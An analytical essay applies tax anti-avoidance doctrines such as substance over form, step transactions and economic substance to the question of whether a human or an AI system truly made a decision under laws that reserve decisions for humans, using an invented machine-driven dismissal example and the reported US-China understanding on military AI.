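# Tax Anti-Avoidance Doctrines as Models for Judging Whether a Human or an AI Really Decided

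## Limits on AI decision-making and the problem of compliance in form only

A delegation limit is a rule that reserves a kind of decision for humans, or caps how much of it an organisation may hand to an AI system. Legislators write such limits into laws on automated decisions, and governments have begun to state them in talks about weapons. An organisation can obey the wording of these limits but defeat their purpose by naming a human as the person who decides and collecting that person's approval every time, while still letting an AI system settle the outcome.

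Tax authorities have faced the problem of compliance in form only for about a century. Taxpayers draw up documents that fit the words of a statute but escape a tax that the legislature meant them to pay. In response, courts and legislatures developed anti-avoidance doctrines, which let a judge look past the form of an arrangement to what the parties did. Similar doctrines might help a judge or regulator tell whether a human or an AI system really decided something. Very little published work compares the two areas, so most of the links between them are inferred. Tax precedents are evidence only of how courts have handled tax.

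### Why reserve a decision for humans

Some reasons to limit AI decision-making concern individual decisions. People who lose a job or a benefit may want somebody to answer for it, and a human official can balk at an order that no rule covers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a much broader reason, arguing that humans could lose their influence over society step by step, without any AI system seizing power.

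Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and states serve human wants fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because firms and governments need human work and thought. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems take over the work, that dependence fades, and votes and purchases have less influence too. Losses in one area then spread to others. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

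People and institutions hand decisions to AI systems because somebody gains from it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight would decide more slowly, and perhaps worse, than a rival that cedes control, and could lose its market. States face the same pressure from other states. They also have a reason to prefer AI systems to officials, because AI systems, if they stay under control, do not take bribes or build independent power bases. Even so, the formal structure of human decision-making may survive. Kulveit and colleagues write that politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions" while they ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the existing law is.

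They list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the remedies, but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. The more value such a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it, and they think companies may delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". A country that enforces its limits may also fall behind one that does not.

The wider argument is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and one other, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside gradual human disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and historical comparisons, such as oil states that can neglect their citizens because they do not need to tax them, but they do not measure how far disempowerment has gone. The case for taking circumvention seriously, however, does not depend on the catastrophe.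 It requires only a rule that forbids delegation and a saving for anyone who delegates anyway, which is much the same combination that gives rise to tax avoidance.

One proposed remedy is to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but the proposal leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Nobody can compile that statistic without a test of who made each decision.

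### The US-China understanding of November 2026

One current limit on AI decision-making has no such test. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human being involved. The first wording covers the choice of a single target during a battle, but the other two may not.

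Two months earlier, at the White House in September, Xi had said the two sides should maintain human "control" over AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Control is a stronger demand than involvement. An officer who presses a key to approve a machine's target list is involved in the strike, but whether she controls it depends on what she knew and whether she could have refused.

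There is also no obvious body to settle what the understanding means. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Xi urged safety coordination in Shenzhen while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Under Bessent's wording, an army could keep the promise by having one person approve everything.

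### A firm that dismisses by machine

Armies rarely publish how they decide, so an invented example from employment is easier to work with. Suppose a statute requires a human manager to decide every dismissal. A large firm runs an AI system that recommends 1,000 dismissals a month. Managers confirm 990 and reject ten. The median confirmation takes 40 seconds, so the fastest 495 take the managers at most five and a half hours in total.

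The managers are the formal decision-makers here, because the rules and documents name them as deciding. The effective decision-maker is the person, body or system whose judgement actually settles the outcome. If that is the software, it has what can be called AI authority, meaning the power in practice to settle an outcome, whatever its formal role. The managers' approval would then be a rubber stamp, given without really considering whether to refuse. The figures are grounds for suspecting this, but they do not prove it.

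*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's economic model, roughly, whoever has the information holds real authority.

In the model a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate looks into the options. The projects all look alike until somebody studies them, and some would be very bad for the boss, the subordinate or both. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability $E$, which she can raise by spending more effort. The subordinate learns it with probability $e$. A boss who has the information picks her own favourite. A boss without it accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice of her own might turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

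$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is her profit from her favourite project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is the cost of informing herself. The term $EB$ covers the cases in which she really decides. The term with $(1-E)e$ covers those in which the subordinate does, although the boss could have overruled him at any moment.

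In this model, rubber-stamping is sensible for someone who knows too little, and need not involve laziness or bad faith. Aghion and Tirole expect more of it when a boss oversees too many matters, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors share the oversight. They mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they first see it when it is finished. A manager with a queue of dismissals and 40 seconds for each is in a similar position. Legislators can give her the right to decide, but she still has to get the information.

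The model also shows why the confirmation rate is weak evidence of who really decided. In its simplest version, $\alpha$ is the chance that boss and subordinate prefer the same project. If the subordinate is always informed, the boss overrules him in a fraction $E(1-\alpha)$ of cases. The managers in the example overrule the system 1% of the time. That figure could come from careful managers who study every file and agree with the system 99% of the time ($E = 1$, $\alpha = 0.99$), or from overloaded managers who study one file in fifty and disagree with half of what they read ($E = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.5$). The monthly report would not distinguish the two groups, so an investigator needs to know what the managers read and what they would have done had the system recommended the opposite.

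Applying Aghion and Tirole's model to AI extends it beyond the human subordinates they wrote about, who have careers and comforts of their own to look after. An AI system may have no such interests, but its recommendations can still differ from what an informed manager would choose, because of an error or because of the target its designers set. Either way, a manager who lacks the information has little basis for overruling the system.

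### Avoidance and evasion

To judge whether the firm has broken the law, tax officials would first ask whether it hid anything. Evasion is illegal concealment, such as failing to report all one's income or dishonestly overstating deductions (Australian Taxation Office, *Tax gap glossary*). Tax avoidance reduces tax through arrangements that are made openly and fit the words of the law but defeat its aim. It typically involves contrived transactions that serve little or no purpose except the tax advantage, according to the British government's statistics on unpaid tax, *Tax gaps* (2025). The Government of Canada's *Tax Gap in Canada* draws a similar line between deliberately ignoring a specific part of the law and following its letter against its intent. The glossary to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) uses the term "abuse of law" for formal compliance that is incompatible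 with the spirit of a law.

The managers in the example really do click to approve each dismissal, and the firm is willing to show an inspector a log of every click. Both sides agree on the facts and disagree about whether the managers "decided" anything. Anti-avoidance doctrines exist for disputes of this kind, in which fraud investigators have little to offer. If the software had instead sent out the dismissal letters by itself and the firm had forged the managers' approvals afterwards, that would be something like evasion, and an inspector could deal with it by finding out the facts.

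Calling an arrangement "avoidance" can suggest that it is lawful, which is often premature. The Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* objects that the legality of much so-called avoidance is unclear until it has been challenged in court. The same caution applies to the 40-second confirmations. Until a court rules on what counts as deciding a dismissal, neither the firm nor its critics can be sure whether the firm has complied.

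### Rules and standards

Legislators could try to remove the doubt by being more specific. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the economic tradeoffs of doing so. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what they did. Rules typically cost more to create. Standards tend to cost more to follow and apply, because people must predict how an adjudicator would treat their plans, and the adjudicator must later work out how the standard applies to their past conduct. People are also more likely to act in line with a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

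In the dismissal case, a rule might require the manager to keep the employee's file open for at least ten minutes. Somebody has to work out beforehand why ten is the right number. The firm then knows exactly what is required, but a manager can comply by leaving the file open without reading it. A standard might instead require her to "genuinely consider" the dismissal. That is quick to draft and can't be met just by waiting, but the firm has to guess how much consideration is enough, and a tribunal may have to reconstruct what happened in 990 short reviews a month.

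Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed a law should be. The invented statute shows why, because it is very short and could be either. If "decide" means "sign", the statute is a rule, and the firm complies with it throughout the month. It is a standard if "decide" means "exercise judgement", in which case a court determines what it requires only once someone sues. Tax systems commonly combine the two, with many detailed rules and, above them, a few broad doctrines for people who follow the rules to a result that lawmakers did not intend.

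### Three ways around the statute

Suppose a regulator begins to ask questions and the firm's lawyers look for a safer arrangement. In every version below, the same people lose their jobs and the managers keep confirming at the same speed.

In variant A, the firm changes the label on the screen from "dismissal decision" to "recommendation". Its lawyers can point out that taking advice does not break the statute.

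In variant B, the firm splits the work among four systems. The first scores each employee's output, the second ranks the scores, the third sets the cut-off, and the fourth drafts dismissal letters for everyone below it. The firm says that each system decides nothing. This is plausible when each system is considered alone, because neither a ranking by itself nor a cut-off without a ranking dismisses anyone.

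In variant C, the firm buys the score from an outside vendor. The firm can then say that it runs no AI system that chooses whom to dismiss, and the vendor can say that it only sells scores and doesn't dismiss anyone. This variant is the hardest to judge because firms buy software for ordinary reasons such as cost and expertise, so the purchase may have nothing to do with the statute.

Substance over form, the principle that legal consequences follow what was done and not what it was called, applies to the new label in variant A. The step-transaction doctrine, which lets a court treat formally separate steps as one transaction, applies to the four systems in variant B. The closest match for the vendor's score in variant C is the US economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to a transaction that lacks real economic effect or a substantial non-tax purpose. Its counterpart in many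 other countries is a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a statute that lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an abusive arrangement even when the taxpayer followed the specific rules.

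## Substance over form, shams and linked steps

In 1935 the highest courts of the United States and Britain each ruled on a taxpayer who had followed the exact words of a tax law to pay less. The American taxpayer lost in January, and the British one won in May. Judges in both countries have since been working out how far to look past a transaction's form.

### The six-day company

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. In 1928 she had a chance to sell the Monitor shares at a large profit. If United had sold them directly and paid her the proceeds as a dividend, it would have owed tax on the gain and she would have owed a surtax on the dividend.

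The Revenue Act of 1928 offered a cheaper route, because shareholders paid no tax when they received new shares under a corporate "reorganization". The Act's definition included a transfer of part of a company's assets to another company, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Gregory had a new company, Averill, set up in Delaware on 18 September 1928. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares, which she sold at once for $133,333.33. She declared a capital gain of $76,007.88 after subtracting a cost of $57,325.45. Averill had done no other business. The tax commissioner ignored Averill and taxed her as though United had paid her the whole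 sale price as a dividend.

The transaction met every element of the statutory definition, and the Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, sided with Gregory. It reasoned that the steps were real, so their purpose was irrelevant, and that Congress had drafted the Act in such detail that judges had little room to read more into it.

In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted much of the Board's argument but reversed its decision. Anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, he wrote, and "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". A transaction within an exemption keeps it even if the taxpayer's only motive was to save tax. But a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganizations so that tax would not obstruct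 ordinary business changes, such as dividing or combining companies. Averill played no part in anyone's business, so Hand held that Gregory's steps were not a "reorganization" as Congress meant the word.

The Supreme Court agreed. Justice Sutherland set aside the tax motive and asked whether what Gregory had done was "the thing which the statute intended".

A judge who applied this reasoning to the invented dismissal statute would work out what the legislature meant by "decide" and then ask whether a 40-second confirmation counts. She would not have to find that the firm wanted to dodge the statute, but she would need some evidence of the statute's purpose. Hand could point to committee reports that explained why the exemption existed. A judge would have much less to work from if legislators reserved a decision for humans without saying why.

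### The Duke's gardener

In Britain in 1930, a rich taxpayer could deduct annual payments he had promised by deed from the income on which he paid surtax, but not wages. That year the Duke of Westminster signed deeds in favour of about a hundred people who worked for him. The House of Lords took one of them, the gardener Frank Allman, as typical in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (decided in 1935, reported in 1936).

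The Duke promised Allman by deed 38 shillings a week for seven years or until one of them died, whether or not Allman worked. Lord Atkin supposed for the sake of argument that Allman's wage had been 60 shillings. On that figure, Allman now drew 38 shillings under the deed and 22 as pay, so he took home the same amount as before. He could legally have demanded 98 shillings, the full wage plus the 38. The Duke's solicitors told him in a letter that nothing in the deed prevented him from claiming full pay on top, but that they expected him to be content with the old total.

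The tax authority argued that the 38 shillings were in substance wages. Four of the five judges disagreed. Lord Tomlin held that the substance of a transaction is the legal rights and obligations it creates, and he wanted any broader doctrine of substance put to rest. Lord Russell held that courts could disregard "mere nomenclature" but could not substitute different rights for those the parties had created. He thought the solicitors' letter expressed only a hope about how Allman would behave.

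Lord Atkin dissented on a narrow point. He read the letter as a contract under which Allman accepted the 38 shillings as part payment of his wage. He agreed that a court must not go beyond the legal effect of the documents, and he found for the Duke in the case of Detmar Blow, who received £2,000 a year but had not been sent a letter.

Allman had a legal right that nobody expected him to use, and so does a manager who can refuse a dismissal but almost never does. The majority gave full weight to Allman's right because he could have enforced it. By the same reasoning, the manager decides every dismissal she confirms, because she could have refused it. The Duke also took on a real risk because, as Lord Macmillan observed, the servants might leave, work for somebody else and still collect their weekly payments. Whether the manager's firm takes on a comparable risk depends on what happens to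 managers who refuse.

### Shams, labels and disregarded steps

Courts that look past form may be doing quite different things, and they need different evidence for each.

Courts may find a sham. The usual British definition comes from *Snook v London and West Riding Investments Ltd* (1967), a dispute over a car on hire purchase. Lord Justice Diplock defined a sham as acts or documents by which the parties mean to give other people, or the court, the appearance of creating legal rights and obligations different from those (if any) they actually intend to create. The test is demanding because all the parties must share that intention. British tax tribunals do sometimes find shams. In a judgment published by BAILII, the Court of Appeal reviewed a 1998 finding that an agreement between a family named Hitch and two companies was a sham.

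Courts may also accept that a transaction was real but deny that it was what the taxpayer called it, as Hand did in *Gregory*. The commissioner had treated Averill and the transfers as nullities. Hand thought that went too far, because Averill was a genuine company and owned the Monitor shares for a few days. He refused only to call the result a reorganization. Confusingly, he also described the steps as "a sham" although they "had their usual effect", a much looser use of the word than Diplock's.

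Or a court may accept that a step was real and still disregard it. A clear example is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *UBS AG v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2016). UBS paid bankers' bonuses to 426 employees in shares of a Jersey company set up for the purpose. Shares that an employee might have to forfeit could qualify for an exemption from income tax, so UBS added a term that forced a sale at 90% of market value if the FTSE 100 share index rose more than 6.5% within about three weeks. Nobody disputed that the term was legally binding or that it slightly lowered the value of the shares.

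The judges ignored the term when they asked whether the shares qualified for the exemption, because they read the statute as covering only restrictions with a business purpose. They still counted the term when they valued the shares. They also refused to tax the employees as if they had received cash, because the employees had in fact received shares whose value could change. A judge who disregards a step therefore leaves it out only for the question on which the statute makes it irrelevant.

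Under these distinctions, variant A, in which the firm renames its system's output from "dismissal decision" to "recommendation", is unlikely to be a sham. The manager really signs, everybody intends the dismissal to take legal effect, and she could refuse, as managers did ten times that month. In *UBS*, the UK Supreme Court quoted Lord Steyn's remark from an earlier tax case that "tax avoidance is the spur to executing genuine documents". Similarly, a firm that relies on its managers' signatures has good reason to make sure they are real.

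A case about rented flats, reported in the Estates Gazette, is closer to variant A than most tax cases are. Landlords let flats only to companies so that the people living there would not gain security of tenure under the Rent Acts. The Court of Appeal found no sham. The companies had paid the rent and carried out their other obligations, so the leases were what they appeared to be, even though the landlords had chosen them to avoid the Acts.

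The finding would change if the firm had privately told its managers never to refuse, the managers had agreed, and both had kept up the paperwork for inspectors. If only the firm's executives knew that refusals had no effect, the managers would not share the pretence, so Diplock's definition would probably not apply. Lawyers disagree about whether every field of law requires a shared pretence. A January 2026 article from the law firm Farrer & Co argues that one person's intention can be enough in the law of trusts.

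Even without a sham, the new label gives the firm little help, because even Lord Russell would ignore it as nomenclature. But he would then look at who had the legal power to dismiss, and find that the manager did. The firm would be at risk only if a court went as far as Hand and asked whether her confirmation is the kind of act the statute means by "decide".

### Joining steps together in American law

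Variant B splits the work among four systems so that no single system dismisses anyone. American courts use the step-transaction doctrine against the same technique in tax cases. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because more tax would be due on the direct path. The court may disregard the stops or rearrange them. In an opinion reproduced by Tax Notes, a company had reported a loss of $2,353,258 on what it called a sale of a subsidiary's assets. The IRS argued that the steps taken together were a liquidation of the subsidiary, for which the law allowed no loss, and the courts agreed.

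Judges use three tests to decide whether steps belong together.

The **binding-commitment test** treats steps as one transaction only if someone was legally bound to take the later steps when the first was taken. The Supreme Court applied it in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). A telephone company moved part of its business into a new company, then distributed a little over half of the new company's stock to its own shareholders in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The shareholders wanted the Court to treat both distributions as one, because a tax exemption required the parent to distribute at least 80% of the stock. The parent had said it expected to distribute the rest but had not promised to. The Court treated the distributions separately, so the shareholders owed tax. Courts have seldom used this test, according to The Tax Adviser.

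Under the **mutual-interdependence test**, steps count as one transaction if the legal relations created by one step would have been pointless without the rest of the series. The U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* concerned three parcels of land that a charity had options to buy below market value. The IRS argued that the transfers depended on one another and that the sellers should therefore lose their charitable deductions. The court disagreed because the charity could have exercised any of the options without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided, so each sale made sense alone.

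The **end-result test** treats separate steps as a single transaction if the parties intended from the outset to take them all to reach the final result. In *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969), Minute Maid bought Tenco's stock for a mixture of cash, notes and its own stock, then merged Tenco into itself some months later. The Court of Claims treated the purchase and the merger as one reorganization. A former Tenco shareholder had asked for this treatment because it would pay less tax that way, so taxpayers can invoke the doctrine as well as the tax authority.

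The choice of test can settle a case. In 1973 McDonald's took over restaurants from a group of franchise owners in a merger and paid them in McDonald's stock. The owners wanted cash, and about six months later they sold nearly all of the stock. If the merger and the sale were separate, the merger was a tax-free reorganization. If they were one transaction, McDonald's had bought the restaurants and could claim larger deductions. The steps would have been separate under the binding-commitment test, because the owners had never bound themselves to sell. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), the Seventh Circuit reversed the Tax Court and treated the steps as one transaction because they met the other two tests. It considered the stricter binding-commitment test better suited to transactions that span several tax years.

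Five years later the Tax Court heard *Penrod v. Commissioner*, in which other McDonald's franchise owners had also sold most of their new stock within a year of a merger. The court found that these owners had meant to keep the stock when they received it, and it treated the merger and the sale as separate steps. The outward events were much the same in both cases, but the evidence about the owners' plans differed. The IRS had opposed joining the steps in the earlier case but argued for it in this one.

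### The four systems under each test

In variant B, four systems score, rank, set the cut-off and draft the letters. The firm would most likely win under the binding-commitment test, because when the scores come out, nobody has promised that a ranking or a cut-off will follow, and the firm can halt the process whenever it likes. The software may start each stage automatically, but that does not create a legal obligation. The test is therefore a poor fit for a process where each stage can follow the last without any promise.

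The mutual interdependence test gives a mixed result. A cut-off is useless without a ranking, and letters are useless without a cut-off, but the firm might also use the scores for pay or training. Under the reasoning in *Klauer*, that separate use could keep the scoring system out of the chain. The firm's lawyers would then have a reason to find a separate use for each of the other systems too, and a court would have to decide whether those uses were genuine.

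The end-result test is the most likely to join the four systems' steps, provided the firm planned from the start to produce a list of people to dismiss. Design documents, purchase orders and internal messages would usually show this. If the firm had instead built the scoring system years earlier for another reason, its case would look more like *Penrod*. The law firm Wood LLP notes that the IRS and the courts have also long considered how much time passes between steps, and the four systems may finish within a second of one another.

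Joining the steps lets the regulator treat the four systems as the single system the example began with, which recommends dismissals. But the manager still confirms each dismissal, so the regulator still has to show that her confirmation was a rubber stamp.

### The British line from *Ramsay* to *Scottish Provident*

British judges have considered more carefully whether to ignore a last safeguard of this kind. For decades after the Duke's victory, they read tax statutes literally and worked out the tax on each step of a scheme separately. *UBS* explains that this combination let avoidance schemes flourish.

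The House of Lords ended it in 1981 with *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*. The scheme created two assets together. One produced a loss to set against a real gain made elsewhere, and the other produced a matching gain that was supposed to be exempt. The two cancelled out, so the taxpayer had suffered no real loss. None of the documents was a sham, but the judges held that they could look at the scheme as a whole, and that a "loss" in the statute meant a loss with some commercial reality.

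The House of Lords went further in *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984), where the scheme did not cancel itself out. The Dawson family wanted to sell their companies to Wood Bastow. To postpone the tax, they first exchanged their shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which then sold the companies to Wood Bastow for cash. The judges treated the two stages as a direct sale by the family. In a passage quoted in a summary of *Furniss v Dawson*, Lord Brightman required two things for this treatment, a planned series of transactions and an inserted step with no business purpose apart from avoiding tax. He added that the step might still have a business effect, as it did here, since the Isle of Man company ended up holding the money.

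Lord Roskill hoped the ruling would exorcise the "ghost" of the Duke of Westminster, whose arrangement Parliament had already stopped by statute. Lord Scarman was more cautious and thought judges would have to find the limits case by case.

In *Craven v White* (1988), the owners of a company also moved their shares to an Isle of Man company, but they did so while still negotiating with more than one party and without knowing whether a sale would happen. The judges let the scheme stand by three votes to two. The majority held that a court could join the steps only if, when the taxpayer took the intermediate step, there was "no practical likelihood" that the remaining steps would not follow. The series also had to be planned in advance to produce a given result, have no purpose except to reduce tax, and actually take place.

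This gave tax advisers a reason to build a small chance of failure into a scheme, since the scheme might then escape. The approach worked in at least one case, reported in the Law Gazette, which the Crown lost partly because the holder of two linked options might have assigned one of them to somebody else before exercising it.

In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution* (2004), a life insurer knew that the tax rules for options on government bonds were about to change. Under the old rules it would owe no tax on money it received for granting an option, and under the new ones it could deduct a loss when the other side exercised that option. Scottish Provident sold Citibank an option to buy bonds at a price of 70, well below what they were likely to be worth. Citibank gave Scottish Provident an option to buy the same quantity back at 90. The parties set the amounts so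 that their payments would balance. Both sides exercised their options after the new rules took effect, and no bonds or money changed hands.

Scottish Provident argued that these were two separate transactions, because the bonds might have fallen below 90, leaving it no reason to use its own option. Taxation (2004) reported that the judges thought the companies had deliberately introduced this small but real chance. As the UK Supreme Court later quoted the decision, the parties could have chosen prices of 60 and 80 and saved the same tax. The gap would still have been 20, and a fall below 80 was less likely than a fall below 90, so they had no commercial reason to choose 90. The judges refused to let "a commercially irrelevant contingency" separate the options, and considered the scheme as the parties had intended it to work.

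The UBS scheme failed partly for this reason. Its designers set the index trigger so that the chance of a forced sale was between 6% and 12%, then bought options that would make up nearly all of the loss. The tribunal put an employee's risk at about a 10% chance of losing 0.8% of the bonus, against a tax charge of 41%. On a £100 bonus, that is an expected loss of eight pence to save £41. The judges also disregarded the condition in a similar Deutsche Bank scheme, under which employees lost their shares if they resigned or were dismissed for misconduct within about eight weeks. Employees largely controlled whether this happened and had a great deal to lose if it did.

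Outcomes are still hard to predict. *Defining Tax Avoidance* (2016), a Cambridge Law Journal note prompted by *UBS*, recalled an earlier verdict on the 2004 decisions: "less chaos but more uncertainty". In a 2025 case about the Royal Bank of Canada, the Supreme Court judges disagreed about when and how *Ramsay* applies. Mondaq's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf* concludes that the law is now unclear.

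### A veto nobody expects to be used

The managers' power to refuse looks much like these contingencies. It is real but rarely used, and the firm can point to it whenever someone says the machine decides. When *Ramsay* was in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Templeman compared such schemes to a play whose actors "reserve the right to walk out" in the middle but never will, because they depend on the people who sold and bought the play. A manager whose job depends on clearing the queue is in much the same position.

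The managers reject 1% of the recommendations, but that rate would not settle the matter. In *UBS*, the Supreme Court ignored a contingency that was several times as likely, because of why it existed. Suppose the firm programmed its system to add ten obviously unsuitable names to the list each month so that managers would have something to reject. Those refusals would have the same function as the price of 90 in *Scottish Provident*, and a court that followed that decision could disregard them when it asked who decides. Ten refusals by managers who read the files and found mistakes would deserve more weight, even though the monthly figures would be identical.

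The comparison fails in one important respect. Whether bonds fell below 90 or the FTSE rose by 6.5% did not matter under the tax statutes, so judges could ignore those events. But a delegation limit is meant to protect the possibility that a human will refuse. A court also cannot disregard the manager's approval just because the firm added it only to satisfy the statute, as it might disregard an inserted step in *Furniss*. Many firms would add human approval for that reason alone, including those that then take it seriously.

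A more usable idea from *Scottish Provident* is to consider an arrangement as its designers meant it to operate. For the dismissals, a court could look at how much time the firm budgeted for each file, what it showed the managers, and what happened to those who refused. If the firm planned for 40 seconds and treated every refusal as an error to be explained, it did not intend the veto to be used. But if it staffed the reviews so that managers could reach their own view, a low refusal rate might only mean the system is usually right.

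### When the statute itself relies on form

Some statutes make their consequences depend on a transaction's form, and in those cases courts follow the form. In *UBS*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that certain tax reliefs, properly read, apply even when the taxpayer set up the whole arrangement to obtain them.

The leading American example is *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 2017. Congress had created a type of company to subsidise exports. An exporter could pay the company "commissions" even though the company did no work, and the company owed no tax on them. The Benenson family arranged for Roth IRAs to own such a company indirectly. These are retirement accounts whose investments grow tax-free, but savers may contribute only a few thousand dollars a year to them. Between 2002 and 2008, more than $5 million passed from the family's business to the accounts.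 The IRS recast the payments as dividends to the business's shareholders, followed by contributions to the accounts far above the limit, and the Tax Court agreed.

The Sixth Circuit reversed. Congress had deliberately created a type of company with no substance and given it tax advantages, so the IRS could not object to the lack of substance. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Mazzei v. Commissioner* (2021), which involved a newer type of export company and more than half a million dollars in Roth accounts. Both cases concerned tax years before Congress enacted the two-part economic substance test in 2010.

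Gregory lost and the Benensons won, though both used companies that did nothing, because Congress had different aims for the two sets of rules. Hand read the reorganization rules as meant for a real business that was reorganizing, and Averill had no business. Congress wrote the export rules expecting the company to be empty.

The same point applies to delegation limits. If a statute makes a dismissal valid once a manager signs it, the legislature asked only for a signature, and a court would have little ground for demanding more.

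## The economic substance test in the United States

In 2010, Congress wrote into the tax code a test that American judges had been developing since *Gregory*. Its effects-based part concerns what a transaction changes in fact, and its purpose-based part concerns why the taxpayer entered into it. A transaction now has to pass both, but judges still disagree about which transactions the test applies to.

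### *Knetsch*, *Frank Lyon* and a split among courts

In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), a man borrowed $4 million from an insurance company to buy annuity bonds from the same company. The loan cost him 3.5% a year and the bonds earned 2.5%, so he lost money before tax. He also kept borrowing against the bonds as they grew, which left almost nothing to fund an annuity. He wanted to deduct the interest from his taxable income. The Supreme Court refused the deduction because he stood to gain "nothing of substance" from the transaction apart from the deduction.

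In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for the taxpayer. An Arkansas bank wanted a new headquarters, but its regulators would not let it finance the building in the usual way. The Frank Lyon Company bought the building, borrowing most of the price from an insurer, and leased it back to the bank. The government argued that the bank was the real owner, so Lyon could not deduct depreciation. The Court disagreed. Lyon was liable for the loan whether or not the bank paid its rent, and the Court described the arrangement as a genuine deal among several parties, "compelled or encouraged by business or regulatory realities" and not shaped solely by tax avoidance.

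The Court listed these features without saying which of them a transaction must have. Judge Jones of the U.S. Tax Court recounts in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) that appeals courts typically considered whether a transaction had real effects besides tax and whether the taxpayer had a business purpose besides tax, but gave the two tests different weight. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, required both. Other courts accepted either one. A third group, which included the Ninth Circuit on the west coast, weighed them along with other factors. The Tax Court follows whichever appeals court would hear an appeal in the case, so two taxpayers with identical transactions could get opposite results because they lived in different states.

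### The two parts of section 7701(o)

Congress settled that disagreement with section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way (apart from Federal income tax effects)".
- The taxpayer's reasons for it include "a substantial purpose" other than its effect on federal income tax.

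For the first part, Jones looked for real dollars that meaningfully changed hands, or a realistic possibility that they would. Money that travels in a circle among related companies doesn't count. The second part concerns the taxpayer's own reasons, which must be substantial. Tax Controversy 360, a law blog, describes a district court ruling that a step can be "in furtherance" of an aim without that aim being a substantial purpose of the step.

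Taxpayers often point to a chance of profit to satisfy both parts. Under the statute, that chance counts only if the present value of the expected pre-tax profit is substantial in relation to the present value of the expected tax benefit. Fees are treated as an expense in calculating the profit. Congress wanted to stop taxpayers from relying on remote and unlikely profits, according to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026).

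Suppose a company pays advisers $1 million for an arrangement that should earn $0.2 million before fees and save $10 million in tax, all in present values. Its expected pre-tax result is

$$0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8 \text{ million dollars}$$

so there is no profit to count. The company would still come out $9.2 million ahead because of the tax saving, which is strong evidence of why it went ahead. If the $0.2 million were instead what remained after fees, the profit would be 2% of the tax benefit. The statute sets no percentage for "substantial", but 2% would be hard to defend.

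Suppose the company's executives in this example honestly but wrongly believed that the arrangement would bring in foreign customers. Before the 2010 statute, a court that required only one part of the test might have let the company keep the $10 million because of that belief. Under the statute, the belief is not enough, because the arrangement must also meaningfully change the company's economic position apart from its federal income taxes.

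### Penalties without a defence

A taxpayer who fails the test owes the unpaid tax and a penalty. Section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code, as published by govinfo, sets the penalty at 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts on the return. For the company in the example, the penalty would be $2 million or $4 million.

Taxpayers can escape many other tax penalties by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, for instance by relying on a competent and independent adviser. Congress removed that defence for transactions without economic substance, so a company that misjudges the test pays the same penalty rate whether or not it took careful advice. The New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) calls this a strict-liability penalty.

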